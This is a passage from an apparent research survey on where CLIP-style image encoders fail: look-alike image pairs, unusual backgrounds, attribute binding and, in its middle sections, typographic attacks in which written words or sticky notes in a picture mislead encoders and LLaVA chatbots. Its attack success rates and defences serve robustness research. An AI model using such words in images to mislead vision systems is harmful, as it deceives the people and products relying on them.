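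Their search experiment suggests that some kinds of look-alike are harder than others. They searched Conceptual 12M, a web dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs, and had crowd workers judge the top five results. Shifting the query raised the share of correct results from 66% to 83% for "a photo of a real {object}", and from 18% to only 38% for "A photo of a {object} pareidolia". Very large shifts sometimes returned a different kind of object.

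### Pairs that CLIP places almost on top of each other

Cohen and colleagues chose in advance which confusion to look for, whereas Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for confusions automatically. They took images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the image-only model. They call these CLIP-blind pairs, reasoning that if two pictures have very different embeddings in DINOv2 but nearly the same one in CLIP, CLIP's embeddings probably leave out a visible difference.

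The MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) test consists of 150 such pairs and 300 simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Chatbots got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, and by that rule most chatbots of the time did worse than guessing.

Two image embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart. A caption could therefore score up to 0.32 higher with one picture than with the other, and a gap of 0.02 can be enough to decide between two captions. The high similarity shows that the difference between the pictures accounts for little of the embedding, but the embedding may still encode it.

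Tong and colleagues also made a version for encoders, MMVP-VLM. They had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relations
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

Each pattern has 15 pairs of images, with a caption for each image. A model passes a pair only if it matches both captions to the right images. For images with embeddings v₁ and v₂ and captions with embeddings t₁ and t₂, that means

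$$(v_1-v_2)\cdot t_1>0>(v_1-v_2)\cdot t_2$$

Random guessing passes 25% of pairs. A model can do much worse if the two captions have nearly the same embedding, because the two products then usually have the same sign and one of the captions goes to the wrong image. A low score can therefore come from the text encoder even though the test was built from similar images.

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 passed 19.3% of the pairs. The best of the ten models tested, a larger ViT-H/14 trained on a filtered dataset called DFN, passed 39.3%. It passed 73% of the pairs on state and 67% on colour, but only 20% on orientation and 13% on text. Tong and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data help with state and colour but leave the other seven patterns unsolved. The differences between patterns are rough, because one pair changes a pattern's score by 6.7 points.

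General-purpose retraining has helped only a little. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues retrained the image encoder of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which then averaged 24.2% over repeated runs. This beats an earlier method's 19.0% but is still close to chance. Fine-tuning aimed at visual detail has helped more. *GenHancer* (2025) raised MetaCLIP's colour score from 46.7% to 80.0%.

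### The same encoder with a language model attached

To test whether the image encoder is at fault, Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14 with three chatbots that use the same frozen image encoder but process its output differently. LLaVA-1.5, for example, passes all 576 patch tokens through a small network into a language model. To get a score comparable to CLIP's, the researchers asked each chatbot whether the picture matched a given caption and used the probability of the answer "Yes".

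CLIP passed 20.7% of the MMVP-VLM pairs. The chatbots LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-3-V both passed 49.6%, and the smaller Phi-3-V passed 31.9%. On the original MMVP pairs, rewritten as captions, the chatbots scored between 30.7% and 50.0% and CLIP scored 14.0%. Knowing which captions are plausible can't explain the chatbots' higher scores, because a model that ignored the pictures would score each caption the same for both images and couldn't reliably match them. The frozen encoder must therefore preserve the relevant difference for many of the pairs that CLIP fails.

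Li and colleagues then looked for what the chatbots do differently. They used What'sUp, a set of photographs in which only the position of an object changes, for example from the left of a table to the right. CLIP passed 1.9% of the left-right pairs in one part of the set, and LLaVA-1.5 passed 93.2%. Training CLIP on LLaVA's data with its image encoder frozen didn't help, even with added captions that swapped "left" and "right". Their own reproduction of LLaVA scored 68.9%, but a version that received only the class token scored 8.7%. Giving CLIP the patch tokens and their positions raised CLIP's score to 22.3%, still slightly below chance.

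The most informative experiment turned LLaVA into a CLIP-style encoder, which produces one vector per image and compares it with captions by cosine similarity. This model passed 95.1% of the same left-right pairs when the prompt used to encode the image included the question, and none when it didn't. So a single vector compared by cosine similarity can represent left and right if the question is available during encoding. CLIP has to compress the image without access to any caption, and in Miranda and colleagues' tests, colour pairings also seemed to get lost at this step.

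Tong and colleagues had blamed the image encoder more directly. They found that LLaVA-1.5 tends to fail on the same visual patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, and that mixing in DINOv2's patch tokens raised its MMVP score from 24.7% to 28.0%. These scores are based on the chatbots' written answers, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues reply that the search for blind pairs compared only class tokens, while the detail is in the patches. They also improved LLaVA about as much as mixing in DINOv2 did by changing how it generates answers, without adding a second encoder.

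The same-encoder comparison identifies the source of the problem only for the pairs that the chatbots get right. Errors on the other half could come from either the encoder or the language model, and a correlation over nine patterns can't distinguish between them, since some patterns may be hard for both. The comparison also covers only one encoder, for which it suggests that many blind pairs are a representation failure for a search tool that stores one vector per image, but not for a chatbot that receives the patches.

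### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The ideal test for backgrounds would show the same animal in two settings, but natural photographs rarely provide such pairs. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) approximated this test with CounterAnimal, 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature site iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured how well one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million web pairs, recognised each animal on each background. For each animal, the photographs on the background with the highest accuracy formed the "easy" group and those on the background with the lowest formed the "hard" group, provided that the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but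 41.8% in trees.

Other encoders also did worse on the hard photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 85.4% of the easy photographs correctly and 70.3% of the hard ones. Encoders trained on carefully filtered data had the smallest drops, a little over nine points. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models, and Wang, Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP learned its own spurious correlations from web data.

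The way they chose the groups weakens this comparison. They kept the photographs on which a CLIP model did badly, and other CLIP models trained on similar data will tend to do badly on them too, for many possible reasons. *From What to How* (2025) used a different test and found the opposite ranking. CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, although it did worse with written text and with ambiguous names such as "crane". That test included 50 artefacts known from existing datasets. The ranking seems to depend partly on which kind of model's mistakes the test was built around.

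The easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree may be perched and half hidden by branches. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked how much this matters by cutting out the animal, placing it on plain grey and enlarging it to fill the frame. The gap for CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap remained without the background, which suggests that many of the hard photographs are hard for other reasons. The background may not account for all of the other 6.5 points either, since the enlargement could help small animals in particular.

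Backgrounds have an effect of their own. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background can change while the bird stays the same. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds against water backgrounds and 70.1% against land backgrounds. CounterAnimal is still used as a background test, for instance in *SwordBench* (2026), but its accuracy gap is best read as an upper limit on the background's effect.

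### Separating background errors from similar-class errors

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to trace each error to a part of the picture. Their method works in four steps:

1. Group the patch vectors of an image into a few clusters with similar content, such as water or feathers.
2. For one cluster at a time, block attention to its patches in every layer, so that the class token can't draw on them.
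3. Record how far the cosine similarity with the predicted label falls, and divide by the total fall over all clusters to get that cluster's share.
4. Compare the resulting map with outlines of the animal and the background from a separate segmentation model. If the map for a wrong prediction falls mainly on the background, count the error as background-driven.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. These errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. About 60% of all mistakes were confusions between classes that look alike, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. GPT-4o judged which classes counted as similar.

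The 1.4 points probably underestimate the background's contribution, because the method explains the predicted label's score rather than its lead over the correct label. Suppose a jaguar's spots and face add 0.20 to the scores for both "jaguar" and "cheetah", and the grass behind it adds 0.02 to "cheetah" alone. The animal supplies 0.20 of the 0.22 added to "cheetah", so the method attributes the error to the animal, even though only the grass puts "cheetah" ahead. An error can come from both the similarity of the classes and the background. The background's true contribution for CounterAnimal may lie between this estimate and the 6.5 points from the cut-outs, though the two studies used different encoders.

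Agarwal and colleagues also built a better-matched test, COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then varied the objects' size, viewpoint, position and orientation, producing 396,000 images in all. Changing the background alone lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Some classes hardly changed and others lost more than 50 points, so a user can't judge the effect on a particular class from the average.

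Some of that loss could come from the editing. According to the conference supplement, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), human raters gave the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. Damage to the object is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the new scenes may still look artificial in ways that affect the encoder.

The table gives results for five of the 18 encoders they tested. The last two columns show each encoder's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

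| Encoder | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Share of errors driven by background | Background-driven errors per 100 images | The same, with the object's size changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 | 21.6 |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 | 20.4 |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3 | 26.7 |
| DFN ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 | 18.5 |

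Changing the object's size makes background errors roughly three times as common. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to small objects, which give the encoder less detail and more background. The two encoders trained on filtered data, DataComp and DFN, make the fewest background errors.

SigLIP 2 is more accurate here than OpenAI's encoders but makes more background-driven errors, even counted per image. This weakens the idea that it scores well on ObjectNet because it associates objects less strongly with their usual settings. The comparison is not entirely reliable, because the method blocks what reaches the class token and SigLIP 2 doesn't have one. Still, SigLIP 2's higher accuracy is not, by itself, evidence that it relies less on backgrounds.

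## Tests with written words: when text in an image overrides what is pictured

Written words are easier to control than a photograph's background, which is hard to change without changing something else. A researcher can add or cover a word and leave the rest of the picture alone. If accuracy is lower on one version, the word is almost certainly the cause.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

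The first detailed study, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), came out two months after CLIP. It examined individual neurons near the end of several OpenAI image encoders, mainly RN50x4. These encoders are convolutional networks, an older design than the vision transformer. Many of their neurons, which the study called multimodal, responded to a subject in any form. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

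A multimodal neuron is a clear case of a shared component, since it contributes to the embedding whether the picture shows a thing or its written name. This would explain why CLIP can classify an apple as an iPod when the apple has a label reading "iPod". Text other than an object's name can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so dollar signs written over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a "piggy bank".

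To measure how well such attacks work, Goh and colleagues wrote a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing about 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made the model classify 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers. "Shark" made it classify 62.2% as great white sharks, and "meow" made it classify 46.5% as Siamese cats. These words were chosen because they worked well, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well an average word would work.

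The apple picture really does contain the word "iPod", so the encoder may represent both the apple and the label, which one-word answers can't show. But the success rates above come from linear probes, which don't use captions, so the wording of the captions can't fully explain them. The probes were trained on ordinary photographs, where a written name rarely contradicts the object, so training did little to reduce their reliance on neurons that respond to both an object and its written name. The embedding could still represent the apple.

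### Spelling without meaning

The same encoders also have neurons that respond only to spelling, such as one for the ending "-ing". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the vector for a picture of the word "King", minus the one for "Man", plus the one for "Woman", is roughly the vector for "Queen". Such arithmetic worked in some cases, but only after the researchers masked the spelling neurons. This suggests that other neurons carry the words' meaning.

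In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested how separately CLIP represents written words and the things they name. They first used only the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 to encode pictures of each class name printed on a white background, and gave every photograph the class of the most similar word picture. This was right for 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a dataset of scenes, and 10.6% in ImageNet, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% for guessing. A photograph of a playground and a picture of the word "playground" therefore share part of their representation. They share less than a photograph and a caption do, since ordinary zero-shot classification with a plain prompt was right for 37.3% and 56.7%.

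The second test used 20,000 English words and 20,000 strings of random letters. Given a picture of a string, CLIP had to find the same string among 20,000 encoded as text. It succeeded for 76.4% of the real words and 61.8% of the nonsense strings. Because nonsense strings have no meaning and CLIP had probably never seen most of them, it must represent the letters or groups of letters themselves. Its higher score on real words could be due to their familiar spelling as easily as their meaning.

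### Separating the two with a projection

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space that carry spelling and directions that carry everything else. They trained one matrix to keep each, with the encoders frozen:

1. Take an ImageNet photograph and its class name, and pick an English word or a nonsense string at random. Make a picture of the string alone and a copy of the photograph with the string written on it.
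2. Encode all of these with CLIP.
3. Multiply every embedding by a matrix W, which has 512 columns and fewer rows, and compare the shortened vectors by cosine similarity.
4. Adjust W with a contrastive loss like CLIP's.
5. Add a penalty that keeps the rows of W close to perpendicular and close to length one.

The score for an image v and a text t becomes

$$\frac{(Wv)\cdot(Wt)}{\|Wv\|\,\|Wt\|},\qquad\text{with penalty}\quad \gamma\,\|I-WW^\top\|$$

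where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The "forget to spell" matrix pulls both versions of the photograph towards the class name and towards each other. The "learn to spell" matrix does the same for the written string, its picture, and the photograph that carries it. Each matrix also pushes apart one kind of pair that the other pulls together.

The penalty lets W select directions but hardly stretch them. If W had 512 rows, it could only rotate the space, which leaves every cosine unchanged. The "forget to spell" matrix classified 50.4% of plain ImageNet photographs correctly with the penalty and 12.9% without it. The best number of rows was 64 for the spelling matrix and 256 for the "forget to spell" matrix.

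| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to class name | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Photograph with a word written on it to class name | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Picture of a real word to the word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Picture of a nonsense string to the string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

The spelling matrix keeps the ability to read and almost nothing else, while the "forget to spell" matrix keeps most of the ability to recognise objects. Materzyńska and colleagues took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading written labels. Accuracy on these rose from 49.4% with ordinary CLIP to 77.2% with the "forget to spell" matrix. The matrix was trained only on images with words added by computer, so the improvement carried over to a new kind of input. A fixed matrix can't add information to an embedding, so in many of the cases where CLIP chose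 the written word, the embedding still contained information about the object, and the error came from how that information was read out.

The separation isn't complete, though. A written word still lowers the "forget to spell" version's accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 23.7 for ordinary CLIP, and that version also loses 6.3 points on plain photographs. Some directions may carry both kinds of information, although dropping half the dimensions would probably reduce accuracy anyway. The experiment also doesn't show that words and objects occupy separate parts of the space, because the penalty applies within each matrix separately and nothing forces the 64 spelling directions to be perpendicular to the 256 others.

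### SCAM: sticky notes next to real objects

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *SCAM*, short for Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note on which they had written an unrelated English word, such as "taxi" for a clock. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words.

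Each photograph has two edited versions. In one, the researchers painted over the word in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they typed the word back in with a standard font. The encoder chooses between two labels, the object and the word on the note, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Across 99 encoders, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and the typed word by 36. The average includes about a dozen weak encoders that lost almost nothing. Encoders that got more than 90% of the clean photographs right averaged about 69% with the handwritten word, a drop of about 30 points. For these encoders, the typed word also worked in about 95% of the cases where the handwritten one did. Typed words are therefore a reasonable substitute for real handwriting, though they lower accuracy somewhat more.

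| Encoder and training data | Word covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels, OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 CLIPA, 336 pixels, DataComp-1B | 99.6% | 74.8% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/32, small CommonPool | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.0% |

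OpenAI's larger encoder scores well below 50%, so it usually picks the written word over the pictured object. The last encoder in the table is hardly affected, probably because it was trained on too little data to learn to read. SigLIP 2 was not among the 99.

### What predicts the size of the drop

Accuracy on images with a handwritten word depends heavily on the training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 encoders that one team had trained on different versions of CommonPool, a collection of image-text pairs from the web. The encoder trained on the unfiltered large version reached 88.7% accuracy with the handwritten word, while the one trained only on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly reached 71.2%. An encoder trained on data filtered by a CLIP model therefore seems to inherit that model's weakness.

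More data of the same kind can also make an encoder more vulnerable to written words. The ViT-B/16 trained on the large version of DataComp scored 80.1% under attack, and the one trained on the extra-large version scored 68.4%, even though it was slightly better on clean photographs. A user who picks an encoder by its ordinary accuracy could easily end up with the more vulnerable one.

Westerhoff and colleagues found that encoders with smaller patches tend to be easier to mislead. The fairest comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which differ mainly in patch size. With the same training data, ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches, did worse for five of six datasets. One possible explanation is that smaller patches make handwriting easier to read. Sharper images should then also make an encoder easier to mislead, but SigLIP ViT-B/16 did slightly better at 512 pixels than at 224. The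 drop in accuracy showed no clear relation to the number of parameters. Larger sticky notes lowered the average accuracy across encoders.

SigLIP encoders did better than most, though this may not be due to their loss function. Among models trained on the same data, SigLIP designs averaged 75.8% and CLIP designs 69.0%, but each average covers only two models. The smaller pair was almost tied, at 77.7% and 76.7%, so nearly all of the difference came from the larger pair.

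### Swapping the encoder inside LLaVA

Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether a chatbot copes better with written words when its encoder is more resistant to them. They used LLaVA-1.5, replacing its usual encoder, OpenAI's 336-pixel ViT-L/14, with the CLIPA encoder from the table. They then repeated the original training procedure with the same 7-billion-parameter language model. When the encoders are tested alone, the handwritten word lowers accuracy by 65 percentage points for OpenAI's encoder and 25 for CLIPA.

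This advantage disappeared inside LLaVA. The original version fell about 42 points, from 97.2% on clean photographs to 54.7% with the handwritten word, and the CLIPA version fell about 44 points, from 89.7% to 45.5%.

A likely reason is that LLaVA uses the patch tokens, and CLIPA's patch tokens seem to encode text about as well as OpenAI's. The two LLaVA versions scored 31.6 and 31.9 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. CLIPA's robustness would then come from its final embedding giving less weight to words that its patch tokens still encode.

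The experiment covered only two encoders and one language model, and the training settings were not tuned. The new version also did worse on clean photographs and on most other tests, so the language model may not have learned to use CLIPA properly. Westerhoff and colleagues note that another group did make LLaVA more robust by installing an encoder trained to withstand adversarial images.

They also give two limits for SCAM as a whole: all the words are in English, and the chatbot tests rely on one simple multiple-choice question. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to that question made little difference. A further limit is that the encoder chooses between only two labels, the object and the word on the note, so the test can't show how often it would choose the word from a thousand labels.

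### Pictures that contain their own captions

CLIP learned to read as a side effect of training, because many web images, such as book covers, posters and advertisements, contain the words of their own captions. *T-MARS* (2023) shows training pairs in which the printed text is the only part of the picture that matches the caption. For these pictures, reading the text is the easiest way to pick out the right caption. The contrastive loss also moves both pictures of the word "apple" and pictures of the fruit towards captions that contain "apple", which directly pushes the encoder to place the two kinds of picture close together.

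In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, researchers ran a text detector over nearly all of LAION-2B. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and about a third of all images contained at least one word from their caption. When they painted out the text in a sample of images, the average cosine similarity with the caption, measured with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, fell to 0.297. It was 0.326 when they instead painted out randomly placed areas of the same shape. At CLIP's maximum scale, that difference of 0.029 changes the odds of a caption about seventeenfold. LAION had kept only pairs that scored above 0.28 with OpenAI's CLIP, so the filter favoured images with their captions written on them.

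To test the effect on training, the same researchers trained small encoders on three million image-caption pairs each. A ViT-B trained on a random sample reached 13.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 13.2% when every image contained text but none of it appeared in the caption, and 2.9% when at least 30% of the caption's words appeared in the image. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from captions repeating the text in the image, rather than from the text alone. Such captions also tend to be shorter, which could account for some of the drop.

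Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested how text in training images affects a model's vulnerability to typographic attacks. About 40% of their 1.1 billion training images contained text. They trained three ViT-B/16 models for the same number of steps: one on all the image-text pairs, one on the same pairs with the text in the images blurred, and one on only the pairs whose images had no text. For the attack, they wrote on each ImageNet test picture the name of a class that OpenAI's CLIP tended to confuse with the correct one.

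| Training data | Plain ImageNet | With a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| Images with text removed | 70.8% | 68.8% |

A random sample of the same size as the filtered set did no better than the full set, so the improvement comes from which images Cao and colleagues removed. Blurring probably helped less because any words the detector missed stayed readable, while filtering discards the whole image if the detector finds a single word. These experiments are the strongest evidence that text in training images causes the problem, but they predate SigLIP 2 and today's much larger training sets. Even in 2023, the benefit on plain ImageNet shrank to 0.3 points for a ViT-L/14, although the protection against written words remained.

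### Keeping the ability to read

Filtering out text works by keeping the encoder from learning to read, but a shop's name, a brand or a book title is often the most useful information in a picture. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort put handwritten stickers with the correct class name on small test photographs, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87% to 100%. It makes sense for a classifier to use written words if they usually agree with what is pictured.

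Training on images without text also makes a model worse at reading. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Cao and colleagues trained two versions of BLIP, a related model that can answer questions, each on three million image-text pairs. One version saw text in every image and the other saw none. The version trained with text scored 19.1% on questions about writing in pictures, compared with 13.7% for the other. The version trained without text was better at searching ordinary photographs, finding the right image first 50.0% of the time, compared with 42.9%. Cao and colleagues accept the weaker reading, arguing that a separate module should handle that task.

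The fault is arguably that the same score counts the word "taxi" as evidence of a taxi, not that the encoder can read. The projections of Materzyńska and colleagues support this, because they recover much of the object's identity from an encoder that can still read. The chatbot results in SCAM also support it. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6 starts from the same OpenAI encoder as the 7-billion version and reads better, yet it scored 84.9% with the handwritten word, compared with 58.4% for the smaller model. Westerhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the opposite relation between reading and robustness, so better reading alone doesn't seem to be enough.

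A plain text query doesn't specify whether the user wants the pictured object or the written word. Captions rarely distinguish a taxi from a sign that says "taxi", and CLIP learned its text embeddings from those captions. With a projection, the user has to choose in advance whether to ignore writing, which suits an animal classifier better than a poster search engine.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) finds that irrelevant text still biases CLIP encoders and the chatbots built on them, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies household robots that printed labels can mislead. Some newer defences target the mixing of written words with pictured content and try to leave the rest of the encoder intact. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads that carry written text in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression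 of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. Other defences, listed in *Dyslexify* (2025), include fine-tuning and Defense-Prefix, a learned token added to the text prompt.

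## Tests with swapped captions, and what probes find in the frozen embeddings

Swapping the colours in a caption adds no new concept, unlike putting a sticky note in the picture. An encoder can therefore pick the right caption only by matching each colour to its object, which is called attribute binding. CLIP mostly fails at this, although probes suggest that the same frozen embeddings often contain the pairings.

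### From Winoground to SugarCrepe

Thrush and colleagues released Winoground in 2022. Each item has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order, and the model has to match each caption to its image. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, appeared later that year. It takes captions of real photographs and swaps their attributes, reverses their relations or shuffles their words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 gets 63% on both the attribute test and the relation test, where guessing between two captions would give 50%. Results like these led to the claim that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words.

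In *When are Lemons Purple?* (2023), Tang and colleagues described a related error, which they named concept association bias. If a picture shows a lemon and an aubergine, CLIP tends to label the lemon purple. One explanation is that "lemon" already suggests yellow, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon" does. Koishigarina and colleagues object to testing binding with captions of this kind, and compare only captions that describe the whole scene. If a picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" includes a feature of each object, while "yellow sphere" leaves out the cube. A model may therefore score "yellow cube" higher just because it is the fuller description.

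*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh et al., 2023) showed that language models could pass ARO and other earlier benchmarks without the images, because so many of the wrong captions were implausible. For example, one ARO caption describes a man in a red helmet on a moped, and its shuffled version, which begins "a dirt with a small road on a red moped", can be rejected without the photograph. SugarCrepe uses fluent, sensible wrong captions instead. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 80% on it when the wrong caption replaces a detail, 73% when it adds one, and 62% when it swaps two. Swaps are still the hardest kind, so implausible captions don't fully explain the binding problem.

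### Probes on the same frozen embeddings

In photographs, certain objects and attributes usually appear together, so Koishigarina and colleagues used rendered scenes instead. Their version of CLEVR, a standard set of synthetic solids, has 5,000 images, each showing two of three shapes in any of eight colours. They also used PUG:SPAR, a set of rendered animals, but it always puts the blue animal on the left and the red one on the right, so a classifier could infer colour from position. To remove this shortcut, they built PUG:SPARE, in which any colour can appear on either side. It has 88,704 images, with 12 kinds of animal, eight colours and four backgrounds.

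First they had CLIP ViT-L/14 choose between each scene's caption and the same caption with the colours swapped. Then they froze the encoders and trained one linear probe per object, with separate probes for image and caption embeddings. The cube probe, for example, predicts the cube's colour from the embedding of any scene that contains a cube.

| Scenes | Right caption over swapped caption | Image probe | Text probe |
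|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |

The smaller ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 gave image-probe scores of 90% to 92% on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with a blind guess among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. That bar is too low. An encoder that merely listed the colours in a scene would let the probe narrow the choice to two. In one CLEVR scene out of eight, both objects have the same colour and the list alone gives the answer, so a perfect list would score

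$$\tfrac18\cdot 1+\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12\approx 0.56$$

In PUG:SPARE the two colours always differ, and the baseline is 50%. The image probes beat these baselines by at least 40 points.

Both encoders therefore record the pairing, but along nearly perpendicular directions. The weights of the image probes and the text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. At least for scenes like these, the failure is in the read-out, because the ordinary score takes the dot product of the image and caption embeddings directly and so hardly registers the pairing.

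Plain similarity measures can also miss information that a trained probe can find. *TIE* (2026) examined the individual word vectors from CLIP's text encoder and found that they don't clearly show which attribute goes with which object, although attention in the first layer does.

### How much a probe score proves

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues reset the CLIP encoders to random weights and trained them to identify all the colours in a CLEVR scene but not which object had which, a bag-of-words task by design. Linear probes still predicted an object's colour correctly 66% of the time from the image embeddings and 85% of the time from the text embeddings.

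Both figures are above the 56% that a probe could reach from a list of colours alone. An encoder can evidently retain some information about pairings even when nothing trains it to, especially for text, where the input already places each colour next to its noun. So a probe score above chance doesn't show that an encoder learned to bind. The gap between CLIP and the control is stronger evidence, and it is 30 points for images but only 15 for text.

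An untrained network can do surprisingly well too. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh used a stricter probe, which passes on a scene only if it ranks every object present, such as "red zebra", above every absent one. With random weights, CLIP's image encoder still passed on 71% of scenes and its text encoder on 60%. The trained text encoder reached 100%. The paper gives both 96% and 88% for the trained image encoder, so training may add as little as 17 points there.

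Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why linear probes can succeed even on a network with random weights. Such a network computes many arbitrary functions of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum will come close to almost any smooth quantity, and a linear probe can find that sum. They tested this on cartoon scenes of four people and two animals by training probes to predict where each figure stood. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in position that the predictions explain. CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 0.87, and the same network with random weights reached 0.45. Raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached 0.995. The pixels contain the positions without any understanding of the scene, so a high probe score alone is not evidence of understanding.

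They suggest checking whether a probe still works when conditions change. Their scenes come in two drawing styles, one with sea animals and one with horses, and the layout follows the same rules in both. When probes were trained on CLIP's embeddings of one style and tested on the other, their predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the untrained network. For the image-only DINOv3, the correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.10 for its untrained version. Most of what the probes found in CLIP seems to be tied to one style. This test concerned positions, so it doesn't refute the results on colour, but a probe trained and tested on one kind of rendering could have the same weakness.

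### Crowded scenes and a search task

Koishigarina and colleagues also increased the number of CLEVR objects from two to ten. The text probes stayed above 80% throughout, while the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. Stricter scoring accounts for some of the fall, since a prediction for a scene with three cubes counts as correct only if it includes all three colours.

They then borrowed a task from psychology called conjunctive search. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contain a single red sphere. The red sphere shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres, so only the combination distinguishes it. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, trained on 800 pictures for each number of objects, found it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Using captions did no better than guessing, and neither did a classifier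 on an untrained CLIP. Because the untrained network fails here, this is better evidence of learned structure than the colour probes.

A linear classifier could solve the task without binding if the embedding held precise counts. In a picture of N objects that are all green spheres or red cubes, the number of red things plus the number of spheres is exactly N. If one of the N objects is a red sphere, it counts twice and the total is N + 1. The classifier could therefore detect the red sphere even if the embedding didn't record that the same object was both red and a sphere. CLIP is known to be poor at counting, so it probably doesn't do this with 35 objects, but it might with five.

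LLaVA-1.5, which uses this image encoder, did badly on the same task in earlier work that Koishigarina and colleagues cite. A system built on an image encoder may not use the information the encoder captures.

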